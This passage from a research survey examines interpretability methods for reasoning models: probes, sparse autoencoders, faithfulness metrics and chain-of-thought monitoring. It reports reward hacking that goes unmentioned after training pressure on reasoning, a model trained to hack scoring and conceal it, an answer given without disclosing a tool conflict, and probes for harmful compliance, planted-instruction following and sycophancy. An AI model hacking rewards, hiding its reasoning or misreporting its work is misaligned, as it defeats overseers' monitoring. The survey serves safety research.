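In one case, the researchers rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers conclude that the model had registered the conflict rather than planned to deceive, though someone who read only the explanation at that token could easily have concluded that it had planned to.

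Explanations with errors can still provide leads. Anthropic had an auditing agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, the agent found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. The success rate is low, but the agent could repeat the audit many times.

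The compute that NLAs need limits their other uses. Each explanation takes up to about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token trace could take 5 million. A linear probe needs much less compute, so it is more suitable for monitoring a model continuously.

### Training that acts on the written reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Google measured the effect on reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended.

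Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage with the results. The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the amount of text about hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

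A researcher who compared only the text before and after training would conclude that the model had largely stopped hacking, when it was probably hacking more. Even the number of hacks it openly discussed may have fallen by much less than 61%. If hacks rose by 26%, as their signs in the solutions did, then for every 100 hacks before training there would be 126 after, and the number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a drop of only 10%. The rest of the fall in wording could come from the model writing less about each hack, or from no longer discussing hacks it considered and rejected.

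Comparing features could mislead in the same way. If a feature fires on words about hacking, its average activation will fall when those words disappear, whether or not the model still hacks. To keep the text constant, researchers could give the snapshots from before and after training the same solutions, some with a hack and some without, with all discussion of hacking removed. They could then test whether a probe distinguishes the two kinds of solution equally well in both snapshots, and better than a classifier that reads only the text. They would also need the comparison run, because any further training can shift activations enough to make an old probe unreliable.

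A probe that still worked would show that the later model represents the hack, but not that it plans one. Training may instead have turned hacking into a habit that needs no deliberation. Researchers could distinguish planning from habit by inhibiting the probe's direction before the model starts on its solution and checking whether unmentioned hacks become rarer. A monitor would get no warning from the text in either case, but there would be concealed reasoning to find only if the model were planning the hack.

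The loss matters because written reasoning can be very useful for catching hacks. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, found that a monitor with access to the reasoning can be far more effective than one with access only to actions and outputs.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can test NLAs on several open models because Anthropic has released the training code and trained NLAs for those models. They can't repeat the measurements on Claude, which require access to its activations, or compare the snapshots from Google's training run. Even experiments that use only a model's outputs may not be repeatable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Opus 4.6's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

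Developers also choose which cases to publish. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic monitored samples of the model's post-training transcripts using features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Readers of a system card see the developer's account of such monitoring but can't search the remaining transcripts for cases the features missed.

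Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute provide some independent evidence. They test frontier models before release and track the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. However, testers would also need the model's activations and a sample of transcripts that Anthropic had not selected to check Anthropic's claims about unwritten suspicion.

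## Testing whether the methods measure reasoning

A feature that fires whenever a model checks its work may represent the checking or only the word "wait". Either would be more active on reasoning traces than on ordinary text, and steering with either might make the model hesitate more. Several studies have tested whether interpretability methods confuse the two, with mostly discouraging results.

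### Reasoning features and a few injected words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the common method of running a sparse autoencoder on reasoning traces and ordinary text, then picking as reasoning features those whose activations differ most between the two. They count a feature as genuine only if it also stays inactive on ordinary text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active on paraphrased reasoning.

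They used 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The models were DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B and five Gemma and Llama models. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each 64-token passage and computed Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation $s$:

$$d=\frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}}-\bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s}.$$

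Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest $d$ in each configuration as candidates. For each candidate, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most in the traces and inserted a few of them into passages of web text. They tried several ways of inserting them, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the passage. They then computed $d$ again, this time between the altered and the original passages.

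Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the candidate features responded to the injected words. These figures count effects as small as 0.2 and use the injection method that worked best for each feature. In the 14 configurations with Gemma 3 and the distilled Llama model, 23% to 66% of candidates showed large effects (0.8 or more). In the distilled model, the only reasoning model in the study, 77% of candidates responded on mathematics traces and 59% on more general ones.

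For the features that did not respond, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detects and write counterexamples, both ordinary texts that activated the feature to more than half its maximum and paraphrases of reasoning that brought it below 5%. Of the 248 features tested, none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many fired on openers such as "Let's break down" or on the formal tone of "We are given".

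The test is hard to pass because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. It also lacks a positive control, such as a reasoning feature planted in a model, so it is unclear whether any feature could have passed.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty helps to cause the problem. Suppose each activation on reasoning text contains a cue of strength $a$, such as the representation of "wait", that always lies along one direction. The rest of the reasoning has overall strength $b$ and varies randomly over $m$ other directions. The penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. The cue keeps a strength of $a-\lambda/2$, while the share of the varying part's squared length that survives is on average at most

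$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt m}{2b}.$$

With $a=b=1$, $\lambda=0.4$ and $m=100$, the cue keeps 64% of its squared length and the varying part keeps at most 5.4%. But the derivation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction apart from the cue. It shows how a sparse autoencoder could miss reasoning that is spread out in this way, but not whether reasoning is spread out.

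A small steering test added three of the top features to Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, each at twice its highest activation. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. On AIME, one feature changed nothing and the other two lowered the score from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 6 and 3. The test had no random direction for comparison, so it can't show whether these features matter for reasoning or whether steering this strong would have damaged the model in any direction.

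These findings apply only to single features chosen by this kind of contrast. Ma and colleagues don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, or that one feature combines a cue with some reasoning. The findings are also compatible with more modest claims, such as that the hesitation features in the transcoder adapters help produce "Wait", since they could do so without representing a check of earlier steps.

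A sparse autoencoder can score well on standard tests even if part of it is held at or near random values during training, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. In one version, the feature directions were random and training could adjust only which inputs activated each feature. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. They could still learn a good deal, so they aren't purely random baselines, but their scores indicate that a readable label is weak evidence that a feature's direction is right. On synthetic data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs, including BatchTopK, found only 7–9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. The 81% explained variance of Yu and colleagues' crosscoders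 is therefore little reason to think their features are the ones the model uses.

### Decodable steps and the computation behind the answer

Li and colleagues examined how strongly a high probe score indicates faithfulness. They had DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B model analyse 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities, then fed its analyses back in and averaged its activations over up to 256 tokens. Probes predicted whether an analysis identified a vulnerability, whether it traced how data flows through the code, and whether it assessed if an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.98.

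A classifier that used only the words in the same passages did about as well as the probes. This is unsurprising, because fixed rules had assigned the labels based on the wording of the analyses. The probes' advantage over the text classifier was also no larger on the model's own analyses than on those of a 70B model. Of the 200 passages, 170 came from the explanation after the chain of thought, not from the reasoning itself.

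To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues took the probe direction for identifying a vulnerability, $w$, scaled to length 1, and fixed each activation's component along it at the average $c$ from other cases:

$$a' = a-(w\cdot a-c)\,w.$$

If $w\cdot a$ is 3 at some token and $c$ is 1, the intervention subtracts $2w$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It was applied at one layer, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response.

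The model's verdict on the code changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The step of identifying a vulnerability disappeared from 13 of the 27 responses that had contained it. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, without correction for multiple tests. The software could read both verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs, so the direction may have changed more than 15 verdicts. These results are some evidence that the direction affects the output, but they don't establish that it controls the step of identifying a vulnerability.

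A jury of three OpenAI models, used as a monitor, did poorly on the same kind of analysis. The models received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and voted on whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. They matched the human label in 42% of 59 held-out cases, while always choosing "correct" would have matched 53%. The test set was chosen to include many cases that a monitor had previously got wrong, so the jury would probably do better on typical ones. Two human experts with the same information agreed moderately with each other, so the jury's failure is not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

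In a second study, a monitor succeeded although the researchers could not find the mechanism. The prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert. The monitor, GPT-5.4, correctly identified whether this hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases, but so did a rule based only on the answer. The researchers ran seven activation-patching tests and found no compact site that controlled the hint's effect.

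Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report separate evidence for the links from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. A paper would mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. By this standard, their authority study supports using the monitor to flag answers in similar cases, but it does not support presenting the traces as accounts of how the model reached its answers.

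### When removing a direction leaves the information in place

Removing a single probe direction is a poor test of whether a model needs some information, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains with an example. Suppose a model stores a fact $y$ in two places, so its activation is $(y, y)$, and a probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the fact. If later layers use the second coordinate, the model works as before, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need the fact.

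Jiang experimented on small sequence models with tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a new probe was almost always as accurate as the old one. Jiang then kept removing directions and refitting the probe until its accuracy fell to chance or the procedure reached a limit, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

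On the even-or-odd task and a permutation-tracking task, removing a single direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 3.9% for random sets. But removing a large enough random set can also reduce accuracy substantially, as it did on a bracket task, where the method removed 100 of 128 dimensions and the random sets were the same size.

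Some probe directions affect a model's behaviour on their own. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing one changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of the statements tested, while removing random features changed it on 0.7%. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, removing probe directions from models that solve Sudoku and mazes had about as little effect as removing random ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) adds a useful control by removing a direction that has already failed validation. If that also changes behaviour, the intervention is probably just disturbing the model.

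Researchers also have to choose the right behaviour to measure. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3 million parameters on Countdown puzzles with explicit backtracking. By the end of the trace, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering the model along such probe directions did not reliably help. In one of the better results, on 256 problems, steering corrected five wrong answers and made three correct answers wrong.

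Nwadike and colleagues take this as a sign that linear directions may be unsuitable for improving reasoning. But pushing the model towards "on track" gives it no information about which numbers to combine, so amplifying the signal might not help it solve more puzzles even if it uses the signal. A more direct test would be to push the model towards "off track" and check whether it backtracks more. The labels for dead ends also need checking, because the paper's example of a dead end has a solution. With 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 left, the model can reach the target of 425 as 450 − (50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10).

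### Testing faithfulness metrics

Many studies measure faithfulness by removing steps from the trace, without looking inside the model. A common metric averages how much each removal changes the probability of the model's answer $A$:

$$F=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|P(A\mid\text{trace})-P(A\mid\text{trace without step }i)\big|.$$

If the probability is 0.9 with a complete two-step trace, 0.8 without the first step and 0.5 without the second, then $F$ is (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. A higher score is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

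Testing such a metric requires traces whose faithfulness is already known. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) provides human labels. Two experts judged whether traces from four models were faithful. For each unfaithful trace, they marked the steps responsible and recorded whether the model had rationalised its answer afterwards or used a spurious chain of reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used these labels to test several metrics. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for detecting unfaithful reasoning in 633 traces.

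| Signal | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score on the step-removal metric | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Wrong answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

On the full set of 1,303 labelled traces, the judge scored 0.782. The step-removal metric did worse than chance, because unfaithful traces tended to get higher scores than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while one rationalising an answer depends more on the text it has written. The metric would then measure how much the answer depends on the text rather than how faithful the text is.

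Checking whether the answer was wrong identified unfaithful traces better than any of the algorithmic metrics, since 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in wrong answers. This may partly reflect how the experts judged the traces. They could not observe the model's computation and may have been influenced by wrong answers, so when a metric disagrees with their labels, the labels could be wrong.

Ground truth can also come from changing the prompt. Angdembay and colleagues collected cases where a model got a problem wrong, then got it right when the prompt suggested the correct answer, but didn't mention the suggestion in its reasoning. The step-removal metric scored 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5 7B at telling these traces from unaided solutions. These labels are noisy too, since the model solved 59% of the problems when it tried once more without the suggestion. The unaided solutions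 also came from problems the model could already solve, where it could more easily recover from a missing step.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) proposes using edited models, so that researchers know which of two explanations matches what the model relies on and can count how often a metric scores it higher. Angdembay and colleagues also cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), who tested similar metrics on constructed cases and found that they performed below chance. Since the negative results come from hints and constructed cases as well as human labels, the annotators are unlikely to be the only cause.

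### Which text both models should read

Comparing two models' activations requires running both on the same text, but any text will be more typical of one model's output than the other's. If the text is the reasoning model's traces, which the base model would rarely generate, the base model's activations may differ because the text is unfamiliar rather than because the model lacks some part of the reasoning.

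*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) shows that training can also change how a model reacts to its own writing. The study measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two tokens. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when it read its own answers than when it read other models' answers to the same questions. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no such difference on the same texts. The effect was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion.

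One control kept the model and the chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with text by another model. The direction that represented uncertainty in the model's own text was nearly perpendicular to the one that represented it in the other model's text. A crosscoder trained on a reasoning model's own traces could therefore find "new" features that have more to do with the model reading its own text than with reasoning.

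The right choice of text depends on the question. *Sparse but Critical* used answers written by the RL model to find where the base model would have to change to produce the same answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly had base models score text written by fine-tuned ones, and found smaller shifts after RL than after SFT. But the RL and SFT models wrote different texts, so some of the contrast may come from the texts rather than the models.

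Researchers can separate these effects by running both models on several kinds of text. The table shows invented results for one feature, in activations per 1,000 tokens.

| Text | Base model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning model's traces | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Another reasoning model's traces | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| The base model's solutions | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Here, training made the model respond more strongly to reasoning traces in general. If the difference had been 6 in the first row and 1 in the other two, the feature would more likely reflect the model's response to its own text. Researchers comparing RL with SFT should also give both trained models the same third-party traces.

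The choice of training text also affects interpretability tools, though perhaps not by much. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, replacing web text in part of the training data with the model's own chains of thought raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance.

### Five measurements and their controls

The failures described above suggest five measurements for any claim about a reasoning feature or direction.

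| What to measure | Controls | Mistake they help to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Information beyond what the text gives a reader | Text classifier, injected words, paraphrases | The feature detects a phrase |
| Causal effect on the claimed behaviour | Random directions, a direction that failed validation, a refitted probe | The intervention disturbs the model in general, or leaves the information in place |
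| Specificity to the trained model | Latent Scaling, several shared texts, a comparison model without long reasoning | The difference comes from the crosscoder, the text or the topic of the training data |
| Behaviour reproduced in the base model, as gap recovered | Random vectors, a better prompt | The base model only needed a push or clearer instructions |
| Stability | New random seeds, other domains, other model families | The result is an accident of one setup |

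A text baseline shows what a probe adds beyond what a particular method can extract from the text, such as a word classifier or a language model acting as a monitor. It can't show that the added information is absent from the text, because a model computes its activations from the text, and anyone with a copy of the model could in principle recover everything in them from the text alone.

Testing specificity requires the comparison model because fine-tuning also leaves traces of its subject matter. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that an agent could identify the subject of a model's narrow fine-tuning from activation differences, even when the comparison was with the original base model. DeepSeek's distillation data was much broader, so the effect may be weaker in its distilled models. Researchers could measure the effect by fine-tuning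 another copy of the base model on short solutions to the same problems.

The performance of probes for unfaithful reasoning can vary with the model and the training data. Angdembay and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish faithful from unfaithful wrong answers in Llama 3.1 8B (0.67) but not reliably in Qwen2.5 7B (0.55). They also trained probes on traces from models told to justify a given answer. Those probes worked on similar traces in all seven models tested, but in Llama they scored an average of 0.431 on the human-labelled wrong answers, compared with 0.616 for probes trained on traces with unmentioned suggestions. Constructed examples that a probe can easily classify may therefore be a poor substitute for the behaviour that researchers want to detect.

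### A claimed verification feature

Suppose a crosscoder finds a feature that fires where DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B checks its results, and most of the feature's decoder norm is in the distilled model. A researcher calls it a verification feature. To test that label, they prepare two versions of each of 200 Countdown solutions, one correct and one with a single mistake, such as "5 + 3 is 9". Neither version contains words such as "wait" or "check". All the test results below are invented.

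Inserting "let me check" into web text strongly activates the feature, so the feature responds at least partly to the phrase. But it also separates faulty from sound solutions with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.55 for a word classifier, so it carries some information about errors that the word classifier misses. That information could still come from the text, because a language model that can add could detect an error such as 5 + 3 = 9 by reading it.

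**Causal effect.** The researcher lets the model continue from the faulty solutions and counts how often it corrects the mistake. The model corrects 60% of the mistakes normally, 40% with the feature switched off, and 57–61% with random features of similar strength switched off, so the feature contributes to correction. If switching it off had only made the model write "wait" less often, without correcting fewer mistakes, "hesitation feature" would be a better name. A refitted probe can still detect the mistakes after the intervention, so the remaining corrections may rely on other copies of the same information.

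**Specificity.** Latent Scaling gives a ratio of 0.5, so the base model already has the feature at about half the strength, although the feature's decoder norm suggested it was new. The difference persists on traces by another reasoning model but is much smaller in a copy of the base model trained on short solutions. Training on long reasoning therefore seems to have strengthened the existing feature.

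Adding the feature to the base model raises its correction rate from 10% to 25%, which recovers 30% of the gap to the reasoning model. Random vectors raise the rate to 12%, and prompting the model to check its work raises it to 15%. The feature also makes the base model change more calculations that were already right, but only 4% of them, up from 2%. This suggests that the feature does not simply make the model revise calculations regardless of whether they are right.

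The feature reappears in four of five crosscoders trained with different random seeds, and a similar one appears in a distilled Qwen model. In both models, the feature does not distinguish working code from buggy code. The evidence therefore supports describing it as an arithmetic-mistake feature that the base model already had and distillation strengthened, but not as a general verification feature.

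## Which reasoning behaviours probes have and have not covered

Most probes of reasoning models predict the final answer or whether it is right. They leave out much of what these models do along the way, such as splitting a problem into parts, picking a method or deciding to call a tool. The table shows coverage as of December 2026. Behaviours marked "Not in the studies reviewed" may have been probed elsewhere.

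| Behaviour | Coverage | Main limitation or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Settling on an answer | Probed with success | Early prediction works mainly on questions with few dependent steps |
| Answering correctly | Probed with success | Probes often detect hard problems instead |
| Going wrong at a particular step | Mostly negative results | The length of the trace predicts the step about as well |
| Backtracking | Mixed results | A direction that induces backtracking detects it poorly |
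| Recalling, deducing, calculating | Probed with success | The labels come from the text |
| Splitting a problem into parts | Probed with success | The words alone do about as well |
| Refusing, flattering the user, giving harmful answers | Probed with success | Probes may recognise the prompt |
| Suspecting a test without writing so | Mixed results | Nobody has an independent record of the suspicion |
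| Calling a tool | One small model, with a crosscoder feature | The score accepts any listed tool |
| Reasoning without written text | Small or special models only | The tasks are short and artificial |
| Working backwards from a goal | Not in the studies reviewed | The text may not show it |
| Choosing a strategy | Not in the studies reviewed | Attempts at one problem share the same starting activations |
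| Deciding to stop | Not in the studies reviewed | Stopping usually follows a written answer |
| Long agent runs with tools | Not in the studies reviewed | The behaviour is spread over many steps |
| Reasoning spread over several agents | Not in the studies reviewed | No single model holds all of it |

### Kinds of reasoning step

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for eight operations: extracting given facts, translating words into formulas, decomposition (splitting a problem into smaller ones), recalling a rule, deduction, algebra, arithmetic, and stating the final answer. They based the list on *How to Solve It*, George Pólya's 1945 guide to mathematical problem-solving. GPT-5 divided correct traces into spans and labelled each one. Its label matched the human majority for 64 of 84 sampled spans.

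The probe reduces each activation to the seven dimensions that best separate the operations, then uses a difference-of-means direction for each operation. Jeong and colleagues compared the probe with classifiers that used only the span's words or only its position in the trace. The table gives the average AUROC on held-out spans.

| Model | Position | Words | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
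| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probe relies on more than cue words. It still scored 0.919 for Qwen3-8B on spans containing vocabulary typical of a different operation. In the middle layers, the activations of even words such as "is" and "of" varied with the operation around them.

But the comparison favours the probe, because activations carry information from the whole trace so far, while the word classifier used only the span. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader can recover them without activations. For decomposition, the word classifier did about as well as the probe.

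The probes distinguished the operations just as well in Llama-3-8B (0.958), which wasn't trained on long reasoning traces, so reasoning training probably didn't create these representations. The representations are also of little use for finding mistakes. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the probes identified the operation almost as well in spans with a factual error (0.955) as in spans without one (0.971). An arithmetic probe would therefore respond to "5 + 3 is 9" much as it does to a correct sum.

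When Jeong and colleagues blocked attention from the first token of a span to the preceding 30 tokens, the signal for that span's operation weakened. The same intervention had no such overall effect on probes for types of discourse in a Harry Potter novel, such as questions and assertions. So the representation of a reasoning step depends on what came before it. The study did not test steering with the directions, so it is unknown whether the model uses this representation to reason.

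The taxonomy has 28 operations, including branching to an alternative and detecting an error, but the main probing experiments cover only eight frequent ones. Some of the others may be common enough to probe. Qwen3-8B's traces contained 490 spans labelled as strategy validation, compared with 285 for decomposition.

### Working backwards from a goal

Decomposition is close to subgoal setting, but none of the eight operations is backward chaining. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) includes both forward and backward chaining in its taxonomy, so researchers can use its definitions for labelling. The harder problem is that a model could work backwards in its activations but write the solution forwards, and researchers then couldn't label the backward chaining from the text.

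*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle that gives n = 10, m = n + 12, l = n + 19, j = l + 17 and x = j + 2, and asks for x. Working forward from n requires a choice between m and l, and only l leads to x, but working backward from x requires no choice because x depends on j, j on l, and l on n. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on solutions in each order. The models that learned the forward order became highly confident in wrong first steps as well as right ones.

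Researchers could probe a forward-trained model just before its first step to test whether it represents which variables lie on the path to x. If the probe picked out j and l but not m, the model would have identified the path before writing anything. Copying in activations from a puzzle whose target variable is on the other branch should then change the first step from l to m.

Countdown would allow a similar test for subgoals. Before a model writes "First I'll make 8", researchers could probe its activations for the 8. Puzzles with the same numbers but a different target would show whether the probe had detected the subgoal or just a number that is easy to make.

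### Predicting what a model will do

Knowing whether a model is about to do something harmful matters more for safety than knowing whether a step is algebra. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, trained probes for six behaviours in four open reasoning models. Three of the tests were multiple-choice questions about short-term reward, survival and wealth. The other three used free-form answers to measure whether the model complied with a harmful request, followed an instruction planted in its data, or sided with a user who was in the wrong.

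To get labels, they cut each response after every sentence, sampled ten continuations and recorded the share that showed the behaviour. A linear probe then predicted this share from the activation at the end of the sentence. It correctly identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and behaviour. Its average error was about 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice tests and mostly 0.1 to 0.2 on the free-form ones.

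Some of that error comes from noise in the labels. If the true probability is 50%, a share based on ten continuations is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to make errors of that size. In one of the study's examples, opening with "Okay" led to compliance in 70% of continuations and opening with "Alright" in 40%. With only ten continuations each, a difference of seven against four could easily be chance.

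Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour has already happened. It predicted the outcome much worse, especially early in the reasoning. They conclude that models have separate features for detecting a behaviour in text and for predicting it. A probe for refusal trained on finished answers may have learned the wording of refusals, which is absent early in the reasoning. But other differences between answers and reasoning, such as style and position, also affect activations and can prevent a probe from transferring.

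The researchers then used the prediction probe to steer the model's output. At each step, the model wrote several candidate sentences, and they kept the one most likely to lead to the desired behaviour according to the probe. In two models, this preserved text quality better than adding a steering vector. In gpt-oss-20b, it worked on two tests where the steering vector had failed and did about as well as the vector on the other four.

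This probe might only detect which prompts the model tends to refuse, just as a correctness probe might only detect which problems are hard. That information wouldn't help in choosing between two continuations of the same prompt, so the successful steering suggests that the probe also tracks the particular response. Comparing the probe with a language model that chooses among the same sentences would show whether the activations were necessary.

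Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, predicted whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful answer. Their probe computes a vector $z_i$ for each token and keeps the highest value so far in every dimension:

$$\bar z_t=\max_{1\le i\le t} z_i.$$

If one dimension takes the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tokens, the probe uses 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so a strong signal persists after the token that produced it. Averaged over models and training sets, this version had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.913 for averaging over tokens and 0.720 for using only the last token. Language models that judged the chain of thought scored between 0.66 and 0.88, but they apparently received no activations or text from the prompt, while the probe used both the prompt and the reasoning.

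In 3% to 12% of responses, either the reasoning or the answer was harmful, but not both. The probes caught roughly 40% of these cases at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. This result matters most for monitoring, but it is based on small groups of examples.

It is less clear that the probe detects what the model intends to do. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained one version on messages in a fixed template asking whether they were harmful, with labels from existing datasets. For Qwen3-14B, this version predicted the model's conduct almost as well as a probe trained on the model's own responses (0.959 against 0.972). A probe can apparently do most of the task by recognising harmful content, presumably because harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests. Kortukov and colleagues' finding that detection predicts conduct poorly may not hold when the prompt itself is so informative. Comparing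 several responses to the same harmful request, some compliant and some not, would separate the model's recognition of harm from its intentions.

Tracking the probe's output over the whole trace helped mainly when the probe transferred badly to new data. For Qwen3-14B on a second safety dataset, AUROC rose from 0.726 to 0.810 when a classifier used the trend and variation of the probe's output, and to 0.894 when that classifier was trained on the new dataset.

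*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) cites Chan and colleagues, who predicted misaligned responses more reliably from activations than from the chain of thought. It also cites Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used activations to detect answers influenced by hints even when the text did not mention the hint.

### Reasoning without a fixed set of answers

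Probes for refusal and harmfulness go beyond mathematics, but their labels reduce a long response to a yes or no. Responses to a request for a business plan or a legal argument have no such label, and two good ones may have little in common. Probes for vulnerability analyses have the same labelling problem, because many of their labels came from fixed rules based on wording.

Researchers could create labels by sampling 50 complete answers to a question, such as how a town should reduce flooding, and having people group them by main recommendation. A probe on unfinished reasoning would then predict the share of continuations that end in each group, much as Kortukov and colleagues predicted the share that end in refusal. The test questions should cover subjects absent from the training data, since a probe could otherwise learn that flood questions usually end in a recommendation for drainage.

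Such a probe would still only predict the conclusion. To study how a model weighs considerations, researchers could change one fact in the question, such as the town's budget, and test whether activations along a direction for cost predict how much the recommendation changes. The most useful cases would be those where the answer changes but the reasoning never mentions the budget.

### Choosing a strategy and deciding to stop

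Nguyen and colleagues studied when models reason linearly, going straight to an answer, and when they check their work and backtrack. In DeepSeek's distilled models, the first word of the trace often determined which kind of reasoning the model used. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to longer responses with more checks and usually better results on mathematics, while starting with "To" led to more direct responses.

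The models often chose the less effective reasoning style. On sums in unfamiliar number bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, they tended to reason directly, and forcing them to start with "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they tended to reason at length and did better when forced to be direct. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to rely on superficial cues because the training data showed which style to use on each problem but not why.

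This evidence comes only from behaviour. Before the first word, the activations are identical in every attempt at a problem, so a probe on them could predict only how often the model will start with "Okay", which the model's next-word probabilities already give.

A more useful target for a probe is how much each problem benefits from careful reasoning. Researchers could force the model to use both openings on many problems, record the difference in accuracy, and train a probe to predict that difference from activations at the last token of the question. If the probe worked on new kinds of problem where the model still chose the wrong opening, the model would represent the need for careful reasoning but not use it to choose an opening. If the probe failed, the model might first have to learn the distinction from better training data.

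The decision to stop is easy to label because reasoning models write a marker at the end of their chain of thought. Developers can use existing probes to judge when stopping would be safe, but this doesn't explain why the model stops. Just before the marker, the decision is already visible in the next-token probabilities. Earlier, a stated answer makes stopping more likely, so a probe may only detect that an answer has appeared.

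To separate these signals, researchers could prepare pairs of traces that state an answer at the same point, one with sound working and one with an error, then sample continuations from each and record how many end within three sentences. If a probe predicted this rate better than the text and length do, its direction would carry information about the decision to stop. Steering along that direction should then change when the model stops without changing the answer it has just given.

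### Models that reason without text

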